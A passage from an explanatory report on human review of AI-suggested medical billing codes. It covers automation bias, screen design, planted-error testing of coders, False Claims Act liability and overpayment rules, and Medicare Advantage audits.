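When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only its search results and quotes were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0 against 61.5 percent). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. In a later round, after people had practised the task, the quotes no longer helped, and seeing the full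 output with a confidence score made people less accurate.

*AI Knows Best?* also found that written reasoning increased over-reliance. Highlighting alone barely changed the tutors' 66 percent error rate on wrong labels, but adding reasoning raised it to 72 percent.

Quotes therefore seem safer than written rationales. But the people who benefited from quotes in the fact-checking experiment didn't see the AI's verdict. A coding screen does show a verdict, the suggested code, so a highlighted passage beside it may mislead coders more than quotes misled the fact-checkers.

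### A highlighted stroke in an office note

In another invented case, a 74-year-old man in a Medicare Advantage plan sees his doctor about his blood pressure. The doctor writes, "Stroke in 2021, fully recovered. Continue clopidogrel." Clopidogrel helps prevent another stroke. The software suggests a code for acute stroke and highlights the word "Stroke".

The man had his stroke five years ago, so the correct code is Z86.73, for a history of stroke. The suggestion is wrong even though the note belongs to the right patient and visit, the doctor is an eligible source, and the highlighted word is in the note. ICD10monitor's *Focus on Fraud* explains that acute stroke counts toward risk adjustment and a history of stroke does not, so accepting the suggestion could raise Medicare's payment to the plan. A written rationale such as "Stroke documented and treated with clopidogrel" could make the error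 more likely, because it sounds like a current illness with current treatment.

Real claims contain the same mistake. *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million*, an audit by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that none of 97 sampled acute stroke codes was supported by the medical record. ICD10monitor reports that 68 of the records described a past stroke. In one of the others, the patient had weakness on one side of the body after a stroke, and the plan would have been paid more for the correct code. A coder who rejects the acute stroke code therefore still has to read enough of the note to find the right one.

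In the invented case, showing the whole sentence would be enough to prevent the mistake. Other problems require more context.

| Problem | What the highlight shows | What the context reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "acute stroke" | The full sentence is "No evidence of acute stroke" |
| Past illness | "stroke" | The stroke was in 2021 and the patient has recovered |
| Family history | "stroke" | The entry is about the patient's father |
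| Uncertainty | "acute stroke" | The doctor wrote "possible" in an office note, where uncertain diagnoses don't count |
| Copied text | "admitted with acute stroke" | The same words appear in every note since 2021 |
| Wrong date | "acute stroke today" | The note is from an earlier year |
| Ineligible source | "acute stroke" | A nurse wrote it, and no provider made the diagnosis |
| Later correction | "acute stroke" | The discharge summary gives migraine as the final diagnosis |

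A longer excerpt that includes the heading above it would usually reveal the first four. MDACE's two-word passages are often too short to include a "no" or a date, which is a reason not to train highlighting tools only to match them. The coder needs the note's date and author to catch a wrong date or an ineligible source, and also needs to see other notes to catch copied text or a later correction.

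Sometimes the warning sign is a lack of supporting evidence elsewhere in the record. The federal audit selected stroke codes from physicians' records when no hospital had reported an acute stroke for that patient in the same year. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) lists similar mismatches, such as an embolism (a blocked blood vessel) in a patient with no record of anticoagulant drugs.

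### Is a highlight better than nothing?

Showing the supporting text probably makes review more reliable for most codes. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word document takes eight minutes to read, which is more than a Scottish coder has for a whole case. Coders without highlights wouldn't read every document for every code either, and some would accept suggestions without looking at any evidence. A link to the passage also lets a second coder or an auditor retrace the decision, which is much harder if the system recorded only a click on "accept".

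A coder may confirm that the displayed passage matches the code and check nothing else. This is usually safe when a doctor lists high blood pressure in the assessment for today's visit, but not for acute stroke or respiratory failure, where the evidence against the code is often elsewhere. For diagnoses like these, a tool could also search for contrary evidence and show it alongside the supporting text. Beside a suggested stroke code, it might display "fully recovered" and a notice that no hospital reported a stroke for the patient that year.

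No published study seems to have tested this with coders, and the closest experiment was discouraging. Jain and colleagues gave people doing a fact-checking task two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but when the AI was right, they did no better than people without help. Contrary evidence might be more useful to coders, because they can check a date or whether a hospital record is missing, while the fact-checkers had to choose between two arguments.

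## How should accepting, rejecting and removing codes be designed?

Accepting, rejecting and removing a code should probably take about the same effort, and the software should never make the choice on a high-risk diagnosis by default. Much of the case for this is reasoning about what people do when short of time. No published experiment seems to have varied these controls on a medical coding screen, so the evidence comes from students, physicians and other reviewers.

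### Ticks, buttons and reasons

Whether the software ticks suggestions in advance determines what happens to those the coder never reviews. Suppose a coder runs out of time to review 100 suggestions, 90 of which are right. If they were pre-ticked, ten unsupported codes go to the insurer; otherwise, the claims lack 90 supported codes. To limit both errors, a hospital could pre-tick routine codes with a long record of accuracy, leave high-risk diagnoses unticked, and hold the claim until the coder has decided on each high-risk diagnosis.

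An accept-all button makes it much easier to accept codes than to review them. On a claim with 15 suggestions, accepting everything takes one click, while deciding on each code takes 15 clicks plus the time to check them. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes the same imbalance in AI writing tools. One group in its experiment had an accept-all option, but a configuration error stopped students who wanted only some of the suggestions from selecting more than one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm the button does.

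The main comparison in that experiment is more useful, because it tested the effect of requiring reasons. University students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing a made-up theory or recommending irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. Students who gave reasons still accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for the rest. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86 against 81 percent), so the requirement helped them tell the two kinds apart. But many of the reasons they wrote were superficial.

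The students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. If a coding tool asks for a reason only when the coder rejects a code, accepting becomes the quickest way through the list, and the requirement could do more harm than good.

The students also wrote only eight reasons each. A coder who handles 60 cases a day, with ten suggestions per case, would have to give 600. That would take 50 minutes even at five seconds each. Most coders would soon choose the same menu item every time. Managers can check for this by comparing the reasons given for right and wrong suggestions. If coders choose "supported by documentation" just as often for both, the reasons are useless. It seems better to ask only about a few diagnoses, and to ask for a fact the coder has to look up, such as which note lists the condition at discharge.

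The effort needed to check a suggested code matters, as well as the effort needed to accept, reject or remove it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. This is a reason to let coders open the discharge summary with one click.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a dollar figure beside a code makes coders more likely to accept it. Hiding the figure during review has little downside if the work queue already takes payment into account.

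The wording of accuracy figures may matter too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Students followed its wrong suggestions less when told it was wrong 20 percent of the time than when told it was right 80 percent of the time. In a later experiment, people given a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI. A coding screen could show how many recent suggestions of a code were wrong, but this alone is unlikely to be enough.

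### Removing codes and admitting doubt

A tool that looks for missing codes gives each one its own row and button. A code already on the claim may have neither, so the coder has to notice unprompted that it is wrong and then work out how to delete it. Listing existing codes beside the new ones, with the same evidence and controls, would fix this. This matters most in chart reviews for Medicare Advantage, which can otherwise end up adding codes without removing wrong ones. The screen also needs a "replace" button. In the earlier stroke example, a coder who deletes the acute stroke code should add the code for a history of stroke, and may forget if that takes a separate search.

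Prompts to remove a code may be less persuasive than prompts to add one. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a list of options to avoid changed participants' decisions less than a recommended treatment or a list of options to consider did. Even so, when the AI wrongly advised against a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it mentioned fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. The comparison with coding is loose, since there are many ways to treat sepsis but a code is either on the claim or not.

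Coders also need an easy way to say they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement. They were more willing when money was at stake, but still less willing than people who saw no advice. In coding, saying "I don't know" often means sending the doctor a query. If a query takes five minutes and delays the bill while accepting a code takes a second, coders will probably send too few queries.

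### Suggestions first, judgement first or on request

| Order of work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions first | Saves the most time | The coder starts from the software's answer |
| Coder's judgement first | Records what the coder would have done alone | Loses much of the time saved |
| Suggestions on request | Leaves the coder undisturbed on easy cases | A coder who doesn't know a code is missing may not ask |

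The best recent comparison of the first two orders involved physicians. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a customized GPT-4's analysis of written cases either from the start or after giving their own answers. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent, while those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing it. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percent.

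Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. Excluding the six who hadn't followed the instructions, the average was 723 seconds, 15 percent longer than the AI-first group's. Users didn't seem to mind either order, as at least 95 percent of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably liked the idea already.

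These results don't show that showing suggestions first is safer for coding. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so physicians usually gained by following it, and the researchers planted no mistakes. In the judgement-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis. The AI-first group has no comparable figure because those physicians never recorded an answer of their own.

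The AI's answers also moved toward the physicians'. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received them, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. A coding tool should therefore finish its list before it receives the coder's codes.

Older research was more favorable to making people think first. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an influential experiment in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk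 of violence, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such measures can worsen automation bias.

An easier option is to have coders read part of the record before they see the list. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and AI summaries of reviews. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. People also tended to underestimate how much the summaries affected them.

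However, reviewers sometimes overrule an AI opinion that comes first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from an AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms.

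Requiring coders to make their own judgement first on every case would mean coding the whole record by hand, which defeats the purpose of the tool. A hospital could require it on a small random sample to measure how much coders rely on the suggestions, and on other cases have them read the discharge summary before the list appears. The tool could also ask about one high-risk diagnosis in advance, such as "Did this patient have acute respiratory failure?" If that question appears only when the software is about to suggest the code, coders will quickly learn to expect the suggestion, so the tool would have to ask it on some other records too.

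### A prompt to a coder and a query to a doctor

When coders respond to a prompt, they decide whether the existing record supports a code. When doctors respond to a query, they clarify the record, and their answer can itself become the support for a code. A misleading prompt or query can cause a coding mistake, but the query can also create the evidence that makes the mistake look correct.

The main professional standard is ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), from the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists and the American Health Information Management Association. Under its definition, any message that presents a provider with a specific diagnosis or documentation option for a specific patient encounter is a query, even if the software calls it a "nudge" or an "alert". The guidance treats the following as leading or otherwise noncompliant:

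- a visible title that steers the answer, such as "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure" instead of "respiratory status"
- any mention of payment or quality scores
- bold, highlighted or automatically filled-in answers
- an interpretation in place of a finding, such as "tachycardia" for a heart rate of 120
- answers that the clinical evidence doesn't support, or no way to give a different answer
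- a yes/no question about a diagnosis that nobody has documented
- a repeat query meant to overturn the doctor's answer, with no new clinical evidence.

Several features of coding screens, including payment figures and pre-ticked answers, would break these rules if a doctor saw them. A language model that turns "oxygen saturation 88 percent" into "hypoxia" while drafting a query would break them too. ACDIS/AHIMA hold people responsible for every query that software sends, and recommend regular audits if nobody reviews the queries beforehand. The guidance is not legally binding.

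Its rule that a multiple-choice query may name a single diagnosis, as long as it also offers something like "other, please specify", looks weak. The doctor can agree with one click but has to type to disagree, as on a badly designed coding screen. The rules against leading queries reflect professional judgement, and it would be worth testing whether doctors are more likely to confirm a diagnosis when it is the only one named.

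The definition of a query doesn't cover code suggestions that only a coder sees, and professional bodies have given less specific guidance on those. *Get Answers to 5 Burning AI Questions From Coding Industry Experts*, from the coders' association AAPC, reports that panelists at a 2025 AAPC conference named critical thinking as a skill to develop, which is advice rather than a standard. The *AI Position Paper* (2025) from IFHIMA, the international federation of health information associations, calls on governments and others to "mandate human-in-the-loop safeguards" for all AI in healthcare, but a screen with only an accept-all button would arguably meet that requirement.

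### How to test whether review works

The most direct test is to plant wrong suggestions in the coder's normal queue and count how many the coder rejects. Testers should also delete some correct suggestions to see whether coders find the missing codes. They can usefully model these mistakes on the vague, wrong and missing diagnoses in the CliniCoCo study. Coders should know that they are being tested but not which cases are tests. Someone must remove any planted codes from the claim before it goes out.

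*Enhancing Inpatient CDI Outcomes*, in the Journal of AHIMA, describes a training workshop whose answer key deliberately included a few inappropriate AI-generated diagnoses. Some participants seemed surprised, but the article doesn't report how many people caught the mistakes.

A fair test needs many planted errors. If a coder catches 13 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 43 to 82 percent. If the coder catches 65 out of 100, the range narrows to about 55 to 74 percent. But planting too many at once makes coders more alert than usual, so it's better to spread them over months or report results for a whole team.

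Planted errors show only how coders handle the mistakes that testers thought of. To find other mistakes, a second coder should recode a random sample of finished cases without seeing the suggestions or the first coder's codes, and an expert should settle the disagreements. The sample has to include cases that skipped review. Hospitals should measure their coders' accuracy in the same way before they introduce the tool, or they won't know whether the tool improved accuracy.

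Unsupported and missing codes need separate error rates. In the earlier example with 1,000 suggestions, the results for Reviewers A and B would be:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported codes, as a share of codes on the claims | 35 of 945 (3.7%) | 65 of 1,015 (6.4%) |
| Missing codes, as a share of supported codes | 70 of 980 (7.1%) | 30 of 980 (3.1%) |

Hospitals should also break down the results by diagnosis. *A Framework to Follow Before Automating Medical Coding*, a Journal of AHIMA article by someone who works for a company that sells autonomous coding, points out that a misconfigured system can repeat one mistake hundreds or thousands of times before anyone notices. It recommends deciding how to audit the system before using it.

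Override rates are easy to collect but mislead in the same way as acceptance rates. Suppose the software used to make 100 wrong suggestions per 1,000, and a coder rejected 65 of them. The coder now rejects 20 wrong suggestions per 1,000, an override rate of 2 percent. If the software has improved and makes only 30 wrong suggestions per 1,000, the coder is catching two thirds of them, about the same share as before. If it still makes 100, the coder is catching only a fifth.

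*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists better warning signs, such as an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy, or a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. Both can be calculated from the recoded sample.

Recording how long coders view the evidence is also useful. A coder who accepts respiratory failure without opening the discharge summary can't have checked whether it still listed the diagnosis. But opening the document doesn't prove that the coder read it, and if managers set a target for viewing time, coders will leave documents open without reading them.

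### A screen for acute respiratory failure

On the screen described at the start, the code for the woman with pneumonia was already ticked, next to a 91 percent score and a figure of $4,632. A safer version might look like this:

| Feature | What the coder sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The discharge summary opens before the suggestions appear | Experiment with shoppers, but evidence on order is mixed |
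| Default | The code is unticked, and the claim can't go out until the coder decides | Professional judgement |
| Accuracy | "30 of the last 100 suggestions of this code were wrong" (an invented figure) | Experiment with students |
| Evidence | The emergency physician's words with date and author, and a notice that the discharge summary doesn't list the diagnosis | Professional judgement; experiments on showing evidence are mixed |
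| Buttons | "Accept", "reject" and "query doctor", equally prominent | Professional judgement |
| Reason | One typed line, whichever button the coder chooses | Experiment with students |
| Payment | No dollar figure | Professional judgement |

The coder would probably choose "query doctor". ACDIS/AHIMA's guidance allows a query about a "possible" diagnosis that is missing from the discharge documents if the clinical evidence supports it, though it says hospitals should use such queries sparingly. A query titled "respiratory status" could quote the emergency note, list the oxygen treatment and let the doctor confirm the diagnosis, rule it out or give another explanation.

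If these steps add three minutes and $3 to each review, they pay for themselves as long as they prevent one $4,632 mistake in about every 1,500 cases.

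## When does a wrong code become a legal liability, and what do review records prove?

A hospital that bills Medicare for an unsupported code by honest mistake has to return the extra money but doesn't owe penalties under the False Claims Act. It can owe penalties if it billed for the code or kept the money despite knowing that the code was wrong, or that there was a serious risk it was. Review records can help show what the hospital knew. It's unclear how much weight a court would give them, because no court seems to have ruled on liability for AI-suggested codes.

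### From honest mistake to false claim

Suppose the coder in the pneumonia example misreads the record and accepts acute respiratory failure, and Medicare pays the hospital $4,632 too much. The mistake is honest, but the $4,632 is still an overpayment. If the hospital's auditors find it six months later, the hospital has to report and return it. If the hospital knowingly keeps the money past the deadline, it can be liable under the False Claims Act, even though the original claim was innocent.

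The Act's text in the U.S. Code (2010) covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. It also covers anyone who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids a debt to the government, which lawyers call a reverse false claim. In a case about a billed code, the government must show that the claim was false, the defendant acted knowingly and the error was material, meaning it could influence payment. A respiratory failure code that doubles the payment is easily material. If another major complication had already put the stay at the top payment level, the hospital could argue that the error wasn't material.

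Private individuals can also sue in the government's name and receive a share of any money recovered. They filed a record 1,297 of these whistleblower suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

### What counts as knowing

The government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to commit fraud. The leading decision on what it does have to prove is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), usually called SuperValu. The Court explained the Act's three forms of knowledge, which might look like this in a coding department:

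- **Actual knowledge:** the defendant is aware that the claim is false. A manager reads an audit showing that a code is unsupported and bills for it anyway.
- **Deliberate ignorance:** the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids finding out. Coders warn the manager that the software often gets respiratory failure wrong, and the manager cancels the audit that would have confirmed it.
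- **Reckless disregard:** the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway. The manager hears the same warning and keeps billing without any further checks.

SuperValu concerned pharmacies that offered discounts to many customers but reported their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as "usual and customary". A lower court had ruled for the pharmacies because someone could reasonably have read that phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It held that whether a defendant acted knowingly under the False Claims Act depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim, not on what a reasonable person might have believed or what the defendant thought afterwards.

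Coding guidelines also leave room for disagreement. A hospital that honestly misreads a guideline hasn't acted knowingly, but a hospital can't defend itself with a reading it believed was wrong at the time.

Allegations that a defendant was warned can be enough for a case to proceed. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a suit against a drug manufacturer that had asked CMS to change a pricing rule. CMS refused and issued guidance that allegedly emphasized the rule, but the company allegedly kept reporting prices its own way. A federal appeals court held in 2026 that these allegations, if true, could show knowledge. A hospital's emails to a software vendor about wrong suggestions might also show knowledge.

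### What a false claim costs

A defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) gives the range as $14,308 to $28,619 per claim for penalties assessed after July 3, 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gives the same range a year later. For the pneumonia claim, the minimum would be

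3 × $4,632 + $14,308 = $28,204,

and the maximum $42,515. The penalty matters even more for small claims. If a doctor knowingly bills for an office visit at a level that pays $20 too much, the minimum is $14,368, or about 700 times the overpayment.

These are the amounts a court can award after finding liability. Most of the cases Gibson Dunn describes ended in settlements, in which the Justice Department has traditionally not sought penalties. A court can reduce triple damages to double if the defendant cooperates fully and reports what it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any legal action has begun and before it knows of an investigation.

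### When the money has to go back

The rules for traditional Medicare are in *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as of August 2026. The rules for Medicare Advantage are in a separate part of the Code.

| | Traditional Medicare | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Who returns the money | The hospital, physician group or other provider | The insurer |
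| What counts as identifying an overpayment | Knowingly receiving or keeping it, as the False Claims Act defines "knowingly" | The same |
| Deadline | 60 days after identifying it, or the due date of any related cost report if that is later | 60 days after identifying it |
| Extra time to look for related overpayments | The deadline pauses during a timely, good-faith investigation, until at most 180 days after the provider identified the first overpayment | No such pause |
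| How far back the duty reaches | Six years from receiving the money | The six most recent completed payment years |

In Medicare Advantage, money counts as an overpayment only after CMS's final deadline for correcting that year's diagnosis data. An insurer that finds an unsupported code before then can delete it. After the deadline, the insurer must return the money unless another valid record supports the same payment category.

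CMS has applied the current knowledge standard to both programs since January 1, 2025. Under the old rules, an organization had identified an overpayment if it should have found it through "reasonable diligence". McDermott Will & Emery's *New Year Brings Material Changes to Medicare Overpayment Rule* (2024) explains that a federal court rejected this standard for Medicare Advantage because it could make insurers liable for mere negligence.

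The new standard is more lenient toward organizations that overlook a problem, but the 60-day period can now begin before anyone has confirmed a mistake. According to CMS, if a provider recklessly disregards an overpayment, the 60 days begin that day. If the provider is actively investigating, they begin when it actually knows about the overpayment. The provider then has to calculate the amount within the 60 days, whereas under the old rules the period began only after the amount had been calculated.

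McDermott Will & Emery argue that the 180-day limit conflicts with the new standard, because an organization still investigating in good faith on day 181 is not being reckless. The argument seems logical, but a hospital that relied on it would risk a court disagreeing.

Keeping an overpayment after being warned about it can be expensive. In May 2026, a psychiatric hospital operator and its executives agreed to pay $32 million over allegations that the operator kept Medicare payments its own consultants had identified as overpayments. They also agreed to stay out of federal health programs for ten years.

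### What insurers certify

Under the contract terms in the eCFR, a Medicare Advantage insurer must also certify that its diagnosis data are accurate, complete and truthful. The chief executive, the chief financial officer or a delegate who reports directly to one of them must make the certification, based on their "best knowledge, information, and belief". The certification doesn't guarantee that every code is right, but an executive who signs after seeing a report that a diagnosis is usually unsupported would have trouble claiming to believe the data were accurate.

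A contractor that generates the data has to make a similar certification. This requirement clearly covers a firm that an insurer hires to code charts, but it's less clear whether it covers a company whose software only suggests codes for the insurer's own coders to review.

In April 2026, another federal appeals court held that a promise to comply with rules in the future can't support a false-certification claim. That ruling probably wouldn't help an insurer, because an insurer certifies data it is already submitting.

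### What the logs could show

Lawyers expect coding logs to become evidence, but this is still a prediction. Gibson Dunn's review of the main court decisions from the first half of 2026 includes no decisions on AI-suggested codes. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026), published in August, calls its theories of AI liability "emerging" and cites no such ruling either. The AI cases it describes involve marketing calls to patients and faked recordings of their consent. Settlements don't answer the question, because companies that settle, as the hospital system UCHealth did over its emergency department coding, usually do so before a court decides whether their claims were false.

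McGuireWoods predicts that both sides will use override logs, exception reports and confidence scores. The table applies that prediction to the records a coding tool might keep.

| Record | How it could help the defendant | How it could hurt the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions and final codes | Coders regularly changed or rejected suggestions | Coders accepted almost everything, including codes the record contradicts |
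| Confidence scores | Doubtful codes went to experienced coders | The hospital billed for codes its own software had scored as doubtful, without extra checks |
| Viewing time | The coder opened the discharge summary before accepting the code | The coder accepted the code in two seconds and opened nothing |
| Overrides | Managers noticed a rise in rejections and had the tool fixed | Rejections piled up and nobody acted |
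| Exceptions, meaning cases the tool flagged for a person | Someone resolved each one before billing | Staff turned off the flags to send out claims faster |

Review records don't prove that a claim was false, because that depends on the medical record. A code that a coder accepted in two seconds may be correct. Review logs are more useful for showing knowledge, mainly if someone in charge saw them. A report that a manager opened and answered is much better evidence than data on a vendor's server that no one read.

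If a hospital bills for 1,000 unreviewed codes, each with a calibrated confidence score of 91 percent, it can expect about 90 to be wrong, though it doesn't know which. A prosecutor could call that a conscious risk. The hospital could reply that human coders make mistakes too, and that billing would be impossible if every known error rate counted as recklessness. That reply is stronger if the hospital can show that its coders would have made at least as many mistakes.

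Investigators may notice a problem before they see any logs. ICD10monitor's *The Algorithm Coded Claim*, an opinion article by a consultant, argues that coders' individual mistakes look random in claims data, while software that repeats one mistake leaves a pattern. CMS screens traditional Medicare claims for unusual patterns before paying them. McGuireWoods says whistleblowers are typically insiders, but Gibson Dunn cites a Justice Department estimate that people who analyze public data have filed more than 45 percent of whistleblower complaints since fiscal year 2024. These analysts can't see a hospital's override log, but the government can demand it once an investigation starts.

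### A diagnosis that coders reject 60 percent of the time

Suppose a hospital's software suggests acute respiratory failure 1,000 times between January and June. Coders reject 600 of the suggestions and accept 400, and the hospital bills for those 400. In July, a manager reads a report showing the 60 percent rejection rate. The hospital doesn't change the tool, and nobody rechecks the 400 codes.

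The rejections don't prove that any claim was false, since the rejected codes never reached Medicare. They might even show that the review works. The danger lies in the wrong suggestions that coders accepted. If all 600 rejections were right, the number depends on what share of the wrong suggestions the coders caught:

| Share of wrong suggestions caught | Unsupported codes among the 400 | Overpayment | Triple damages plus penalties |
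|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | 67 | $310,000 | $1.9 million to $2.8 million |
| 65% | 323 | $1.5 million | $9.1 million to $13.7 million |

The table assumes that each unsupported code added $4,632. The last column also assumes that the hospital acted knowingly on all those claims, so it is the worst case.

The same 60 percent rejection rate is therefore consistent with no false claims or with hundreds. The hospital could estimate the number by rechecking 50 of the 400 accepted codes. It would expect about eight to be unsupported if coders had caught 90 percent of the wrong suggestions, and about 40 if they had caught 65 percent. At eight minutes per record, the recheck would take less than a day, though long inpatient records could take several days.

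Under SuperValu, the July report can't show that the hospital knew earlier claims were false when it submitted them. Individual coders may have known that the software was unreliable, but the Act doesn't specify when an employee's knowledge counts as the employer's. For claims after July, the hospital's best defense is that it trusted its coders to catch the mistakes, but this is less believable because it never tested whether they did.

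The earlier claims could still lead to liability if the hospital kept the money. The government could argue that the hospital was reckless to ignore the report. On CMS's reading, that recklessness would have started the 60-day clock in July. The hospital could reply that a report about rejected codes gave it no information about the accepted ones. The government's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the check was inexpensive and each mistake cost Medicare thousands of dollars, but a court could rule either way.

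If the hospital had rechecked 50 codes and found eight unsupported, it would have had actual knowledge of eight overpayments. It could then have paused the deadline while it investigated the other 350. A Medicare Advantage insurer in the same position couldn't pause it. The insurer's contract also requires it to make a timely, reasonable inquiry if it finds evidence of payment-related misconduct, although a high rejection rate alone may not count as misconduct.

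### Who could be liable

The hospital or physician group that submits the claim is the most obvious defendant. According to an article in the National Law Review, providers remain responsible for the accuracy of their claims however they generate the codes. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer is ultimately responsible for its contract with CMS even if it outsources the coding. A physician group or contractor that knowingly gives the insurer false diagnoses can also be liable for causing a false claim.

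A software vendor could be liable for the same reason, though this seems to be untested for coding tools. In June 2026, two companies that assessed patients' health, and the founder of one, agreed to pay $56.5 million over allegations that they caused Medicare Advantage insurers to submit false diagnoses. Those companies supplied diagnoses themselves, so the comparison with software is loose. The case against a vendor would be strongest if customers had reported that a suggestion was usually wrong and the vendor kept it because it raised revenue. A vendor that made an ordinary programming mistake and fixed it promptly probably didn't act knowingly.

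Contracts often make the customer responsible for compliance, and some require the customer to cover the vendor's legal costs. McGuireWoods predicts that prosecutors would present such clauses as proof that the hospital knew the tool had limits. This prediction may overstate the clauses' value as evidence, since a standard disclaimer does little to show whether a particular code was wrong. The government can still sue either company, even if the contract determines which one bears the cost.

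A coder who knowingly enters a false code could be personally liable, but one who misses a mistake while working through ten suggestions in eight minutes almost certainly isn't. Gibson Dunn describes health care settlements in which executives, physicians and a founder paid, but it mentions no staff coders. Coders are more likely to be witnesses or whistleblowers than defendants, since they know which suggestions they keep rejecting and whether anyone listened when they complained.

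### Does a human reviewer protect the organization?

Human review protects an organization only if it gives the organization an honest reason to believe its claims are right. A hospital could argue that it did not know any codes were false because a trained coder had approved every one. This is a serious defense under SuperValu, and audits showing that coders catch most mistakes would support it.

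However, review in name only may help show recklessness. If managers know that coders have 20 seconds per suggestion and accept nearly everything, a coder's click is weak evidence that anyone believed the code was right. *The Algorithm Coded Claim* calls for human oversight that is "real, not nominal". Snell & Wilmer read the federal inspector general's 2026 guidance as a sign that perfunctory sign-off on AI prompts won't satisfy regulators. These are the opinions of people who advise health care companies on such risks and have some incentive to emphasize them.

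Poor review isn't automatically reckless. *The Algorithm Coded Claim* argues that an organization using autonomous coding without independent monitoring would find it very hard to argue that it had none of the three forms of knowledge. This is probably too strong, because a hospital that sincerely but foolishly trusted its software may have been only negligent, and negligence isn't enough for liability.

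This gives hospitals a reason not to test their coders. Suppose one hospital plants wrong suggestions, as in the tests described earlier, and finds that its coders catch only 35 percent of them. Another hospital never tests its coders. If neither changes anything, the first has produced evidence against itself, while the second can say it didn't know. But that excuse weakens once coders complain or an audit finds a problem, because refusing to investigate after a warning can be deliberate ignorance. The first hospital can also act on its result by slowing the pace of review, rechecking the codes it has already billed and returning any overpayments before the deadline.

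## What have audits and settlements found in Medicare Advantage?

Federal auditors have found that medical records almost never support certain Medicare Advantage diagnosis codes, and several insurers and medical groups have paid large sums to settle allegations about how they collected codes. These results don't show how often codes are wrong in general, because auditors pick codes they already suspect and most settlements leave the allegations unproven. None of the settlements seems to have depended on AI-suggested codes, but several involved steps that AI tools can now do faster, such as searching old records for unreported diagnoses.

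### How CMS audits a contract

CMS's main audit program is risk adjustment data validation (RADV). It tests whether medical records support the diagnoses that raised an insurer's payments under one contract, and a large insurer has many contracts. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) gives the steps for 2024 payments, which depend on visits in 2023:

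1. CMS uses two models to predict which members' risk scores would fall most in an audit. It keeps those who rank in the top quarter on either model, after excluding some groups such as hospice patients.
2. It randomly selects 35, 50, 100 or 200 of these members from each contract. The ten contracts with the most eligible members get samples of 200.
3. The insurer has nearly five months to send signed records of face-to-face visits, up to two for each payment category under audit.
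4. Certified coders review the records. If the first coder doesn't find support for a category, a second coder reviews the record, and a third settles any disagreement.
5. CMS recalculates each member's risk score and payment from the codes that the coders confirmed.

The insurer then has 60 days to appeal, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* (2026).

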